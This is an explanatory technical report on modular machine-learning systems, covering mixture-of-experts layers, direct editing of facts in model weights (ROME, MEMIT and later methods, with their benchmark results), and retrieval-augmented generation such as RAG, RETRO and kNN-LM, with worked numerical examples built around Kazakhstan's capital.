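# Modularity in machine learning systems: separate knowledge stores, retrievers and expert models

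## What it means to build a model from separable parts

A language model is a program that predicts text. Most language models store what they have learned in a single set of numbers that one training process adjusted together. Facts about geography, the rules of French grammar and a tendency to refuse politely are all stored in these numbers, without labels. Researchers call such a model monolithic. A modular system splits the work among parts, or modules, that engineers can train, replace or remove without retraining the rest. A module can be a collection of documents, a table of facts, a search component or a whole neural network.

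Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in March 2019 and restored the old name in September 2022. Asked to name the capital, an undivided model whose training text stops in 2021 will probably answer "Nur-Sultan". It recalls the answer from its weights, the numbers set during training, without looking anything up. Information stored this way is called parametric knowledge, and nobody can simply open the model and find the entry for Kazakhstan. Correcting the answer takes either a direct edit to the weights, which has its own problems, or further training on new data, which risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

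The same model can also work with a knowledge store, here a set of encyclopaedia articles outside the model, and a retriever, which selects entries from the store for a given input. The retriever fetches the article on Kazakhstan, the system places its text next to the question, and the model answers from that text. When the name changes, an editor rewrites one article and the model's parameters stay the same. A user who doubts the answer can also read the article.

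The division is less clean than it looks, though. The model still has "Nur-Sultan" stored in its weights and may output that name instead of using the retrieved page. The retriever may also fetch an old article. How well the parts are separated varies a great deal between designs and has to be measured.

### Predicting text, and finding it

The numbers inside a model are its parameters, or weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and basic training is one exercise repeated an enormous number of times. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and the training program compares this forecast with the token that did come next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Over a text of T tokens it adds up to

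L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summing over t = 1 to T.

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers L. It normally nudges all of them at every step, which is one reason facts and skills end up mixed together.

Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is easier to interpret than the loss itself, and lower values are better. A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on them, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens.

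Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and process it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. For example, in "Kazakhstan renamed its capital", the vector for "its" can take in information from the vector for "Kazakhstan". The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by another matrix.

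An embedding is a vector that represents a token, a sentence or a document. Training arranges embeddings so that items with related meanings lie close together, which makes similarity search possible. The system computes an embedding for every passage in advance, then computes one for the question and returns the passages with the highest scores. The score is often the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If the question has the embedding (2, 1), a passage on Kazakh cities at (3, 1) scores 7 and a passage on Saturn's rings at (−1, 2) scores 0. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

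*Modular Deep Learning*, a survey by Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), describes explicitly modular networks as having three components: modules that engineers can update without changing the other parameters, a routing function that chooses which modules to use, and an aggregation function that combines the chosen modules' outputs. The best-known design with all three is the mixture of experts.

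### The mixture-of-experts layer, with numbers

A mixture of experts, or MoE, replaces the feed-forward block of a transformer layer with several parallel feed-forward blocks, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) give a simple version in *Mixtral of Experts*, their description of the model Mixtral 8x7B. For an input vector x and n experts E₁ to Eₙ, the output is

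y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₙEₙ(x), where g = softmax(TopK(x·W)).

W is the router's small matrix, with one column per expert. Multiplying x by W gives each expert a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to minus infinity. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to one and every rejected expert gets a weight of exactly zero. The layer can therefore save computation by skipping the rejected experts.

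Suppose there are three experts, k is 2 and the token's vector is x = (1, 0.5). The router's columns are (1, 2), (2, −2) and (−1, 1). The scores are then 2, 1 and −0.5, so the router keeps experts 1 and 2. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, their weights are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27.

| Expert | Router score | Weight | Expert's output | Weighted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
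| 1 | 2.0 | 0.73 | (2, −1) | (1.46, −0.73) |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.27 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.81) |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | not computed | (0, 0) |
| Sum | | | | (1.46, 0.08) |

After expert 1 is deleted, the router selects experts 2 and 3, with weights of 0.82 and 0.18. If expert 3 produces (−4, 1), the layer's output becomes (−0.73, 2.64), which is far from the old output. The layer still runs without an error, but whether the model still works depends on whether the later layers can use that vector, which we can't tell from the formula.

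Deleting expert 3 instead would leave this token's output unchanged, provided the softmax is applied only to the scores of the chosen experts. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes the standard layer as applying the softmax to all the scores before the experts are chosen. In the example, the weights would then be 0.69 and 0.25, because expert 3 receives some of the total weight even though it doesn't run. Deleting it would raise the other two weights back to 0.73 and 0.27 and so change the output.

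Total parameters grow with the number of experts in the model, while the parameters active for a given token grow with the number of experts chosen to process it. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two per token, so 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a much sparser model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each of its MoE layers has one expert that always runs and 384 others, from which the router picks six per token. About 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or 3%, are active at a time.

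The experts in an MoE layer train jointly with one another and with the shared parameters that every token passes through, such as the attention blocks and the embeddings, so they are not necessarily specialists in the everyday sense. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that standard designs typically optimise routing for load balancing (using all experts about equally), not for semantic transparency. Engineers adopted the MoE layer to get more parameters for the same computation, and any separability is a side benefit.

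### Why engineers want the parts separate

The argument for modules is much older than language models. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) listed three expected benefits: separate groups could work with little communication, one module could change drastically without changes to the others, and a person could study the system one module at a time. He also observed that the systems usually cited as problem cases were already highly modular. Evidently, the benefits depended on how a program was divided into modules, not just on dividing it.

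Parnas's test case was a small indexing program. It reads lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by moving words one at a time from the front to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. The conventional division follows the flowchart, with one module each for input, shifting, alphabetising and output, plus a controller. All of them work directly on the stored lines, so they depend on the storage format. Parnas proposed a different division, in which only a line-storage module has access to the format. Other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line 40.

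Parnas then considered changes to the design, such as moving the lines out of main memory when they no longer fit, or no longer packing four characters into each machine word. Either change would affect every module in the flowchart version but only one in the other. He called the principle behind the second version information hiding. Each module conceals a design decision that is likely to change behind an interface that reveals as little as possible. He acknowledged that frequent calls between modules would make a naive implementation much slower, and that his assessment of comprehensibility was subjective.

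Parnas pointed out in the paper that the two versions of the program could be identical once assembled into machine code. The modularity is in the representations people use to understand and change the program, while the machine runs only the assembled code. A trained network has no separate representation of this kind. Its weights are both what runs and all that people can change, so any boundary between modules has to exist in the running system, along with any inefficiency it causes.

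Colin Raffel applied the software analogy to trained models in *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software* (2021). He objected that developers release a pretrained model and then leave it unchanged until a better one replaces it. If Python had been treated this way, he wrote, it would still lack Boolean variables and Unicode. Open-source projects improve through patches, which are small changes that contributors submit and maintainers test and merge. Each step of gradient descent changes every parameter, so it doesn't produce anything like a patch. Raffel looked for training methods and architectures that would, and much of this report covers two of his candidates. One is mixtures of experts, in which a developer could add, remove or update one expert while the other parameters stay fixed. The other is models that consult a collection of data, which can be updated by changing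 only the data.

Raffel illustrated the idea with an invented community model called CLAMP. Two institutions train it further in parallel and merge their changes into version 1.0.1. A third group proposes a way to shrink it, but the maintainers reject the patch because the smaller model does worse on a new test of English by non-native speakers. Students add a module for other languages. The story ends with version 2.0.0, which has a better architecture and is trained from scratch, so even in this ideal case modular maintenance only postpones a full retraining. Raffel repeated the argument in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, where he conceded that modular reuse was still rare in machine learning and that it was unclear what testing a model rigorously would mean.

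Advocates of modularity claim five benefits, and a system can deliver some without the others. Easier inspection means a person can look at a part and tell what it contributes. Easier updating means a change to one part has the intended effect and no other. Removal means deleting a part gets rid of what it held. Attribution means a person can trace an answer to the document, expert or contributor behind it. Parallel development means separate groups can build parts without pooling their data or waiting for one another.

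Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models* makes most of these claims. Hospitals could contribute an expert model while keeping their records private, and a developer who discovers that one module learned from copyrighted or personal data could remove it without retraining. The post adds that substantial research is still needed to validate this, and that some existing methods for combining experts require access to the training data, which removes the privacy benefit.

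Parallel development is the easiest of the five to get without the rest. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training a separate specialist for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding and instruction following, and then training a single unified model to imitate them. The developers can work on the specialists as separate projects, but the model they release has no mathematics module that anyone could remove.

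### The objection from scale

A general worry, however, is that a boundary fixed in advance limits what training can discover. Under joint training, every part adapts to every other, and something learned for one purpose can serve another. A boundary between the parts prevents both.

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years, AI researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This always helped in the short term, but progress then levelled off until a general method with far more computation overtook it. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with programs that also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed systems that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal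 tract. Sutton advised building in only the methods that find structure, and leaving out the structure that people have already found. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a rebuttal, *A Better Lesson*, within a week.

Sutton was writing about chess strategy and phonemes, but his lesson needs only a small extension to cover modules. A designer who puts medicine in one expert model and law in another is assuming that knowledge divides along that line. Wang and colleagues, who favour modularity, say that sorting the training data into predefined domains constrains learning and limits overall performance.

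There is some direct evidence that keeping parts separate can lose the benefits of training them together. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) trained small networks on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus. Networks that learned to find a maximum alongside multiplication could master multiplication at roughly a third of the size they otherwise needed, a benefit that would be hard to guess beforehand. But adding tasks didn't always help. With a prime modulus, training on addition as well as the other two tasks made multiplication harder to learn. Self-driving cars are a larger example. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), the field moved from pipelines of separate modules towards joint training because errors in one module spread to the next. The jointly trained systems are still seriously difficult to interpret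 and verify, as one might expect when the modules are no longer separate.

Sharing can also do harm. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe how training signals from different tasks interfere with each other, and how conflict between languages hurts models that cover very many of them. In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026), three experts and a small gate handled a mixture of code and ordinary prose better than one model of the same size trained on both. The whole system had about 20 million parameters, so this result is only suggestive.

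*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) suggests that joint training often fails to find good boundaries between modules by itself. On tasks generated from known rules, networks whose modules matched the rules perfectly could outperform monolithic ones. Ordinary end-to-end training did not find those solutions, often even when the network received explicit information about which rule applied, and the remaining advantage over monolithic networks was often small. A good division can therefore be useful, but we can't rely on either the designer or gradient descent to find it.

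The bitter lesson seems to count most against designs where people choose both the boundary between parts and what each part contains. It counts less against designs where people choose only the boundary and training determines the contents. Sutton's own account of computer vision fits this view, since the networks that won kept convolution, a built-in rule that applies the same small filter all over an image. The MoE layer is also built in, and it has remained useful as models have grown, to 1.6 trillion parameters in DeepSeek's case.

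### Three tests and a price

A system can look modular in a diagram because diagrams show its parts as separate boxes. Three tests help to check whether the parts are separate in the system itself, and the Kazakhstan question can illustrate each test.

The update test changes one part and checks that the intended behaviour changes and nothing else does. After an editor replaces "Nur-Sultan" with "Astana" in the article, the system should give the new name, even when the question is worded differently, such as where the Kazakh government sits. Its answer about the capital of Mongolia should stay the same. People tend to test too little for unintended changes, and this testing gets harder in production software, where several models use one another's outputs.

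The removal test deletes one part and checks that the system has lost what that part held and that the rest still works. If someone deletes the article and the system still answers "Nur-Sultan", the fact was also stored in the weights, and the removal failed. A single benchmark is weak evidence either way. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports switching off groups of experts and measuring the damage. It concludes that a claim of modularity is unsafe until it holds on an independent body of text, on more than one metric and under a conservative statistical threshold.

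The inspection test checks whether what a person can see in a part explains the system's output. A right answer shown beside the right article is weak evidence, because the model might have given the same answer without the article. A better check is to edit the article so that it names Almaty, Kazakhstan's capital until 1997, as the capital, and then repeat the question. If the answer is still "Astana", the article did not determine it.

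A part that is easy to remove may still be hard to inspect. An engineer can quickly delete an expert from a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, but the expert is a set of matrices with millions of entries, and reading them doesn't reveal what the model has lost. A document in a knowledge store is easy to read, but deleting it may not remove the information from the system if the model memorised the same sentence during training. Removability may be enough for someone who has to honour a deletion request, but an auditor who wants to know why a system gave a certain answer needs a part that can be read and evidence that the system used it.

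Every case also raises a fourth question: how much does the division reduce capability or increase computation or size? The answer depends heavily on the comparison. Mixtral matched or beat Llama 2 70B, an undivided model from Meta, on most benchmarks with about a fifth of the active parameters. But Jiang and colleagues point out that active parameters reflect only the computation. The memory needed to serve the model depends on its total of 47 billion parameters, so Mixtral needs more than three times as much space as an undivided model of 13 billion parameters that does about the same work per token.

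## Editing facts inside an undivided model

When people call modular systems easier to update, the natural comparison is with changing a fact directly in the weights of an undivided model. Researchers call this knowledge editing or model editing. They usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and an edit replaces the object, so (Kazakhstan, capital, Nur-Sultan) becomes (Kazakhstan, capital, Astana). The best-known methods, called locate-then-edit, look for the layers where the model recalls the fact and then calculate a small change to the weights there.

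### Finding where the model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They ran a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the first run, they recorded every internal vector. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single vector, at one token and one layer, to its recorded value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector matters for recalling the fact.

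Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL assigned to the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward blocks contributed up to 6.6 points at that token and the attention blocks only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

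Their editing method also worked best in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm this. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported that causal tracing can locate a fact in different layers from those where editing works. A successful edit at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

### The rank-one change

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats the second matrix of a feed-forward block, W, as a memory of keys and values. The input vector k is the key, which represents the subject, and the output vector Wk is the value, which carries what the model recalls. Before changing W, ROME computes the key by averaging over short texts that end in the subject's name, then searches for a new value v\* that makes the model predict the new object. The search penalizes changes to how the model completes "Kazakhstan is a".

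If keys have length one and nothing else is taken into account, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)kᵀ.

The added part is a column multiplied by a row, which is what "rank one" means. For the key k, the output is exactly v\*. For another key q, the output changes by (v\* − Wk) times the dot product of k and q.

Suppose the key for Kazakhstan is (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the key for Uzbekistan is (0.71, 0, 0.71). Their overlap, measured by the dot product, is about 0.5, so about half of the change made for Kazakhstan also applies to Uzbekistan. This unintended change may or may not be enough to stop the model from naming Tashkent as Uzbekistan's capital, but further edits add more such changes.

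ROME reduces the leak with a matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, which records how strongly keys typically vary in each direction. The fraction of the change that reaches q becomes

kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k.

Suppose C is diagonal, with 9 for the coordinate the two countries share, which many subjects use, and 1 for the others. The fraction is then 0.056/0.556, or 0.1, and Uzbekistan receives a tenth of the change instead of half. The weighting steers the edit away from directions that many keys use, but it can increase the unwanted change for a particular pair. With 1 for the shared coordinate and 9 for the others, the fraction rises to 0.9.

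Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to which an unedited model is likely to assign low probability. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, the new, false object was more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the true object was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. The edits worked in one direction only, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needed separate edits. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to maintain them.

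*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method for making larger numbers of edits. It calculates one change that fits a batch of new facts while disturbing a sample of old keys as little as possible, and spreads that change over several layers. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the new object was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases and for 88.6% of reworded prompts. The score for similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures, which is chance level.

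### Whether the consequences follow

These scores compare the probabilities of two objects for an isolated fact, but changing one fact can change others. If the musician Prince gains a brother, his mother gains a son. The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records also change, because Prince founded the label.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark to test this. Its questions cover six matters:

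- logical implications of the new fact
- chains that continue from the new object
- chains that lead to the edited subject
- other names for the subject
- other correct objects of the same relation, such as Prince's existing siblings
- other facts about the subject that should stay the same

The evaluation included only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. The edits nearly always carried over to other names for the subject. The lowest scores came partly from edits that damaged other answers. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, only 37.6% of the answers that should have stayed the same were still correct. When an edited model got a question wrong, it usually gave a new wrong answer, produced unrelated text or declined to answer, rather than repeating the old answer.

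Cohen and colleagues got the best results with a much simpler method, which left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The comparison somewhat favours the prompt, because the relevant fact had already been selected, and a working system would have to select it for itself.

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models could answer questions that depend on a chain of two to four facts. In one example, they changed the creator of the film *WALL-E* to James Watt and moved the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model then had to name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. Before editing, GPT-J could recall every individual fact and answered 40.5% of the chained questions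 correctly. After editing with MEMIT, it recalled 96.2% of the edited facts but answered only 7.0% of the chained questions correctly. With ROME, it answered 7.4% correctly.

Letting the model write out its reasoning raised ROME's score to 19.9%, probably because ROME attaches the new fact to the subject's name, which may not appear in a chained question until the model writes it down. GPT-J was not good at such questions before editing, and it still lost most of the ability it had. A stronger reasoner might recover more.

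### Natural questions and long sequences

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether editing could correct mistakes that models actually make. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. Six methods, each correcting one error at a time in Llama-2-7b-chat, succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, whereas earlier work had reported about 96%. Success rates ranged from 1.2% for GRACE, which looks up edits by their internal vectors, to 61.1% for fine-tuning a small part of the model.

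Yang and colleagues attributed much of the gap to how earlier researchers had scored the answers. Those researchers used teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the correct answer into the model token by token and checks each prediction, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions. They also cut the output at the length of the correct answer. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which passes if the tester keeps only the first two words.

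The table shows the percentage of successful edits on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b as the marking becomes more realistic. WISE stores edits in added parameters.

| Marking | ROME | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 98.5 | 100 | 90.8 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 96.7 | 100 | 76.5 |
| Another model judges the answer | 95.4 | 100 | 70.0 |
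| Model decides when to stop | 47.8 | 20.2 | 4.6 |
| Prompt also includes task instructions | 55.6 | 52.8 | 10.8 |

Most of the drop occurs when the model has to end its answer by itself, so some of these failures are correct answers followed by repetition or nonsense. This is better than not learning the fact, but a user would still see the nonsense.

Results were worse when many edits were made in sequence. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, the three models edited by fine-tuning still answered 40.5% of the edited questions correctly on average. With the other methods, the average was about 3%, and with ROME it was close to zero. But fine-tuning also destroyed most of what the models had known about unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all of that knowledge but got only about 2% of the edits right.

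The damage builds up gradually. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT for five batches of 20 edits, each new batch made the model forget more of the first one. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had found a similar pattern in GPT-J, with a steady decline followed by sudden collapse.

### Constraining the change

One way to reduce such leaks is to restrict edits to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. AlphaEdit, the best-known method of this kind, multiplies the weight change Δ by a projection matrix P. *BetaEdit* (2026) explains that P is chosen so that PK₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are the keys to protect. The edit therefore changes the output for those keys by ΔPK₀, which is zero. If Uzbekistan's key is among them, the leak in the earlier example disappears.

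In practice P is computed from a limited sample of keys, so it is only approximate. *BetaEdit* measured the leak in Llama-3-8B and found that it grew with the number of edits and was often larger than MEMIT's. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists two later methods, EvoEdit and LOKI, that extend the constraint for long sequences of edits.

Published results for AlphaEdit differ widely. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit retained 2% of 7,000 edits to LLaMA-3 on zsRE, a standard question-answering dataset. *MindBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 79% of 10,000 edits on the same dataset with a model from the same family. The most likely reason is a difference in how many facts were edited at once, since MEMIT also does far better with one large batch than with many small ones. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) derives an update rule under which making AlphaEdit edits one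 at a time produces the same weights as making them in a single batch. This should remove the extra errors caused by editing in sequence, but not the errors a single batch would also make.

*UltraEdit* (Gu, 2025) reports the largest number of edits, with high accuracy for up to 2 million. It calculates each weight change in one step from an internal vector and its gradient. The old claim that weight editing collapses after a thousand changes therefore no longer holds for every method. Whether an edited model can reason with the new facts is a separate question.

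Editing has also improved answers to reversed questions in diffusion language models. These models fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so an editor can attach a fact to its object as well as its subject. Using this approach, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another. Existing editors for ordinary models gained less than three points. On QAEdit, however, only 32.5% of previously wrong answers in the first model and 44.6% in the second became at least partly right.

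### Leaving the weights alone

Memory-based editors keep new facts outside the original weights. Zhong and colleagues proposed a simple one, MeLLo, which stores edits as sentences. The model splits a question into steps. At each step it gives a provisional answer, retrieves the closest stored sentence and revises the answer if the two conflict. With GPT-3.5 and real changes such as new heads of government, MeLLo correctly answered 91.1% of chained questions when the memory held the edit for one question, and 85.5% when it held the edits for all 1,868.

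Other editors store facts in a trained component. *MEMOIR* retained 87% of 15,000 edits on LLaMA-3, answered 78% of reworded questions correctly and left 98% of unrelated answers unchanged. MindBridge trains a small, separate memory network on the new facts, and a connecting layer converts its output into a form the main model can use alongside the question. After 10,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3, it retained 99% of the edits, answered 86% of reworded questions correctly and left 93% of unrelated answers unchanged. These scores barely changed when Li and colleagues increased the number of edits to 60,000. Engineers who switch to a new main model can keep the memory network and retrain only the connecting layer.

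MindBridge is already a modular design, but its memory is hard to inspect because the facts sit in the weights of the small network. These results also come from the older benchmarks, on which Yang and colleagues found inflated scores.

If the old weights are kept, the model still contains the old fact and may produce it instead of the new one. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) addresses this with LightEdit, which retrieves relevant facts and lowers the probability of the model's original answer while generating the new one. In the Kazakhstan example, it would supply "Astana" and suppress "Nur-Sultan".

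### What an alternative has to beat

The advantage of editing the weights for a single correction is that the model stays the same size, runs at the same speed and needs no retriever. The edit is easy to undo if someone kept a copy of the change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that even without a copy, the pattern a rank-one edit leaves in the weights can reveal which layer was changed.

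An alternative to the undivided model can be called "easier to update" if it still works when there are many changes and people ask about them in their own words. It should handle at least the 60,000 edits of MindBridge, and ideally Gu's 2 million, whether it deletes a database row or rewrites an entry in a learned memory table. It should also score above 38.5% on natural questions with free generation, and get the consequences of an edit right more often than a model given the new fact in its prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, already advise developers to try external memory first and to edit weights only in small steps.

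External memory also becomes less reliable as edits accumulate. With GPT-J, MeLLo answered 38.9% of MQuAKE's invented chained questions when the memory held the edits for one question, but 14.2% when it held those for 3,000. Storing a new fact is easy, but the system still has to find it among the others and use it correctly.

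## Retrieval from a document store that can be replaced

The memory-based editors described above store only corrections outside the model's weights. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) stores much more there, such as an encyclopaedia, a company's files or a news archive. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), and most systems that answer questions from documents still follow the steps in that paper.

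### From question to answer

The document store is prepared before anyone asks a question. Lewis and colleagues split each article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word passages, 21 million in total. BERT, a small transformer, turned each passage into an embedding. The software library FAISS then arranged the embeddings in an index, a structure that finds the vectors closest to a question's embedding without checking all 21 million.

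When a question x arrives, a second copy of BERT encodes it. The retriever scores passages by the dot product of the two embeddings and keeps the best few, five or ten during training. A softmax over their scores gives each passage z a weight, p(z | x). The system then joins each passage to the question and runs the generator, a 400-million-parameter model called BART, once for each passage. The probability of an answer y is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

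p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z).

Suppose the retriever finds a current article on Kazakhstan with a score of 2 and an old travel guide with a score of 1, which gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. With the article, the generator gives "Astana" a probability of 0.9 and "Nur-Sultan" 0.05. With the guide, it gives them 0.1 and 0.85. The weighted total for "Astana" is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or 0.68, and the total for "Nur-Sultan" is 0.27. The old guide lowers the probability of "Astana" from 0.9 to 0.68 but doesn't change the system's answer.

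The sum can be taken in two ways when an answer has several tokens. RAG-Sequence calculates the probability of the whole answer under each passage, then adds the results. RAG-Token adds the probabilities across passages at each token, then multiplies the sums, so different passages can supply different parts of an answer. For example, two passages of equal weight might each support one part of a two-part answer. One gives the first part a probability of 0.8 and the second part 0.1, and the other does the reverse. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.08, while RAG-Token gives it 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. This may be why RAG-Token was better at writing clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which often combine two facts.

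RAG correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. T5, a single model with 11 billion parameters and no retriever, answered 34.5%. Later systems often put all the retrieved passages into one prompt instead of summing probabilities across passages as RAG does. This works with an ordinary language model and needs no extra training.

### Where the store joins the model

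*Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists three places where retrieved material can enter a model: its input, its middle layers or its output. RAG adds text to the input, as does Atlas, a later model whose developers trained the retriever and the language model jointly. This method works with any model that reads text, including one available only through a web service. But the model has to process the passages again for every question, and long inputs take a lot of computation.

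RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, feeds retrieved text into the model's middle layers. It divides its input into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it retrieves similar chunks from a database, along with the 64 tokens that followed each one in the original document. A small encoder converts the retrieved text into vectors. Extra blocks in the main model, called chunked cross-attention, let each position draw on those vectors, much as ordinary attention draws on earlier words. The passages retrieved for one chunk mainly inform the next, because a search based on words the model has not yet written would reveal the words it has to predict.

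With a database of 2 trillion tokens, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile, a large collection of varied text, while using 25 times fewer parameters. But the main model needs training to use the new blocks. Borgeaud and colleagues added them to an existing transformer fairly quickly, but this still requires access to the transformer's weights.

The nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, combines the two sources at the output. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) built a store with one entry for every token in a collection of text. Each entry pairs the vector that the language model computes for the preceding words with the token that came next. To predict a token, the system computes the vector for the current text x and finds the stored vectors nearest to it. Each neighbour i, at distance dᵢ, then votes for its own next token:

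p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−dᵢ), summing over neighbours whose next token is y.

The final forecast mixes this distribution with the model's own:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x).

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Kazakhstan is" and the search returns three neighbours. Two continue with "Astana" and one, from an older page, with "Nur-Sultan". For simplicity, each name counts as one token.

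| | Astana | Nur-Sultan |
|---|---|---|
| Distances of the neighbours | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Sum of exp(−d) | 0.418 | 0.135 |
| Probability from the store | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Probability from the model alone | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Mixture with λ = 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Mixture with λ = 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Khandelwal and colleagues found that a λ of 0.25 worked best when the store held the model's own training text, and 0.65 when it held text from a new domain. In this example, with λ at 0.25, "Nur-Sultan" would still be more probable than "Astana", by 0.53 to 0.40, even if an editor removed the old page and every neighbour's next word were "Astana". The correction takes effect here only when λ is above one third.

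With this method, a model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, with a store built from 3 billion, reached a perplexity of 13.7, compared with 15.2 for the same kind of model trained on all 3 billion. A store of books also lowered a Wikipedia-trained model's perplexity on books from 34.8 to 20.5, though a model trained on books reached 11.9.

These designs differ in how independent their parts are. In a system that puts text in the prompt, an engineer can replace the language model and keep the store. In a kNN-LM, the stored vectors normally come from the language model, so replacing the model means rebuilding the store. A kNN-LM's store is also much larger, because it holds a vector for every token instead of one for every passage.

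### Swapping a store and removing its contents

Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing the document store would update RAG's answers. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, and listed 82 positions, such as President of Peru, whose holders had changed in between. RAG correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the indexes swapped, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders.

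The weights were the same throughout, so the change came from the index. This is good evidence that the system is easy to update, but the test was narrow. Every question had the form "Who is the President of Peru?" and was about a fact that had changed, so the test didn't show whether the system can handle reworded questions or whether replacing the index accidentally changes other answers. The system also got about three in ten questions wrong with the right index.

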